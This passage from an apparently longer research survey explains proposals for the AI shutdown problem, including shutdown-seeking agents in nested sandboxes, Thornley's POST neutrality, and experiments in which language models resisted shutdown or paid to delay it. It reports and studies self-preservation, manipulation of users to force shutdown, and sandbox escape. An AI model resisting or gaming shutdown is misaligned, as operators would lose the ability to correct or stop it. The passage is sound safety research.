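In the middle row, the agent values shutdown exactly as much as normal work, so it has no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other. Thornley, Roman and colleagues point out that this approach, called utility indifference, makes the agent act as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

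Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking agent might manipulate people. In one of their examples, an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images so that its users will turn it off. They see this as a safe failure, because the designers can switch the agent off and improve its environment before trying again. They also suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the operator reduces the agent's computing power until it can't manipulate anyone but is not quite off. This makes misbehaving a worse route to shutdown than doing the work.

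This answer works well for disturbing pictures. It is weaker if the agent can do serious damage before anybody reacts, and it depends on the operator recognising the misbehaviour. Goldstein and Robinson leave open the possibility that no environment would work for a superintelligent agent.

Training can also produce the wrong goal. An agent that is rewarded for pressing its shutdown button might learn to value the pressing itself, and disable the button so that it can keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related problem in which an agent values the steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

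A newer version keeps useful work among the agent's goals. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) makes shutdown the agent's main goal and the useful task a secondary one, to pursue if it can't shut down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that restrict what a program can access. The inner one is weak enough that an agent with any worrying capability could break out and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible.

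Conitzer lists several ways this could fail. The agent might blow up the world to ensure its own shutdown, create other AI systems to confirm that it had succeeded, or delay while it arranged more favourable conditions. Conitzer therefore wants the agent to shut down quickly and with little effect on its surroundings, and sees research on impact and reversibility as a useful complement. People might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the safety valve no longer worked, or come to depend on an agent that one day reaches the button.

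### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley wants an agent that neither seeks nor resists shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses the word "trajectory" for a possible life of the agent, from its start until shutdown. The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
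2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent might always prefer making three paperclips in two days to making two in two days, but choose at random between either of these and making one paperclip in one day.

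No ordinary utility function can represent this. If a one-day life had the same utility as each of the two-day lives, the two-day lives would also have the same utility as each other. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but can't choose between pistachio and either one.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. Thornley's argument that a POST agent won't do this has four steps:

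1. In the real world, an agent can rarely choose how long it will run. It can only make some lengths more or less likely, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories.
2. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. A customer with no favourite flavour won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias a wheel that picks one.
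3. A POST agent therefore won't pay to make one length of life more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always costs some time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals, so a neutral agent doesn't resist.

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. Resisting costs it one paperclip.

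| Action | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. In both cases, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip, so it allows shutdown.

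The argument has exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley would address this by providing several ways to shut the agent down. The agent might also regard successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If resisting and surviving led it to expect ten paperclips instead of two, neither action would be better for both lengths, and Neutrality wouldn't settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent might also create other agents that do resist. Exact copies would be neutral too, and Thornley thinks people could more easily detect the training of a different kind of agent than watch for every form of resistance.

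### The price of ignoring the odds

To make such an agent useful, Thornley extends Neutrality so that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. If it gives equal weight to a short and a long life, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Investing is sensible if the agent has a 99% chance of still running later, as in Thornley's example. But the scores would be the same with a 1% chance, even though investing would then earn only $0.03 on average.

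*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that better evidence is needed to justify that loss. In one experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once told exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about situations where the stakes are catastrophic and the request is clear.

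### Training agents to satisfy POST

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Each run lasted a fixed number of steps unless the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. In the main example, the agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one.

The agents played many runs in the same grid without remembering the earlier ones. In the i-th run, a coin of value c earned

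λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is 0.9, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. If the agent has chosen three long runs and one short one, the best short run now earns 1.11 and the best long run 0.9. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

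The researchers measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 means it always chooses the same one. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents with an ordinary reward. The agents with the new reward collected 90% of the value available for their chosen length, compared with 94% for the others.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their language-model results, and reran those experiments with larger models. In the corrected version from October 2026, the four models learned to choose fairly randomly between shutdown times in new tasks, while still choosing the better piece of work at least 99% of the time, by the paper's measure of usefulness.

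In a harder test, the models could sacrifice some quality in their work to make a late shutdown more likely. In one question, a model had to summarise a legal case. It could raise its chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75% by spending time on a script to manage its own running time. This would lower the quality of its summary by 2 points no matter when shutdown came, but raise its expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A neutral model would decline this trade. The table shows how often the models accepted such trades, including in a follow-up test where they had less to gain.

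| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Training helped every model, and added randomness alone would not explain the results, since two of the rates in the last column are below 50%. But Neutrality requires a rate of zero. The model gpt-oss-20b had a neutrality score of 0.88, close to the 0.90 that a perfectly random chooser would average on this measure, yet it paid in three-quarters of its answers on the main test. It had nearly learned the behaviour that POST requires, but not the behaviour that is supposed to follow from it. Larger models may get from the first to the second more reliably,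 but these experiments don't show that.

Even a perfect POST agent, which would let the operator switch it off, could have a reason to seal the flood gate first. POST removes its reason to give anything up for a longer life, but not its concern for what happens to the gate afterwards. If nobody will make repairs after the agent shuts down, an agent with the restoration goal (GF p) still does better by sealing the gate than by guarding it.

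### What each remedy removes and leaves

The table assumes an agent that pursues its goal exactly as written.

| Remedy | Idleness or drift | Over-verification | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Remains after the deadline | Ends at the deadline if the agent trusts its clock | Less attractive over a short period |
| Probability threshold | Remains | No longer required, but still acceptable | Remains, and can become compulsory |
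| Effort penalty | Agent waits | Stops when a check costs more than it gains | Can become more attractive |
| Impact penalty | Discourages only drift that counts as impact | Harmless checks remain | Discouraged if the penalty is large enough |
| End date with handover | Remains after the handover | Limited to the report | Removed for the gate if the operator must be able to open it |
| Tolerance of repaired lapses | Agent keeps guarding and repairing | Replaced by ordinary monitoring | Less attractive if repairs are reliable |
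| Shutdown as the final goal | Ends at shutdown | Possible only before shutdown | Agent may try to make its own shutdown permanent |
| POST | Remains while the agent runs | Remains, but the agent won't pay to run longer | Remains for the gate, but the agent won't pay to disable its off switch |
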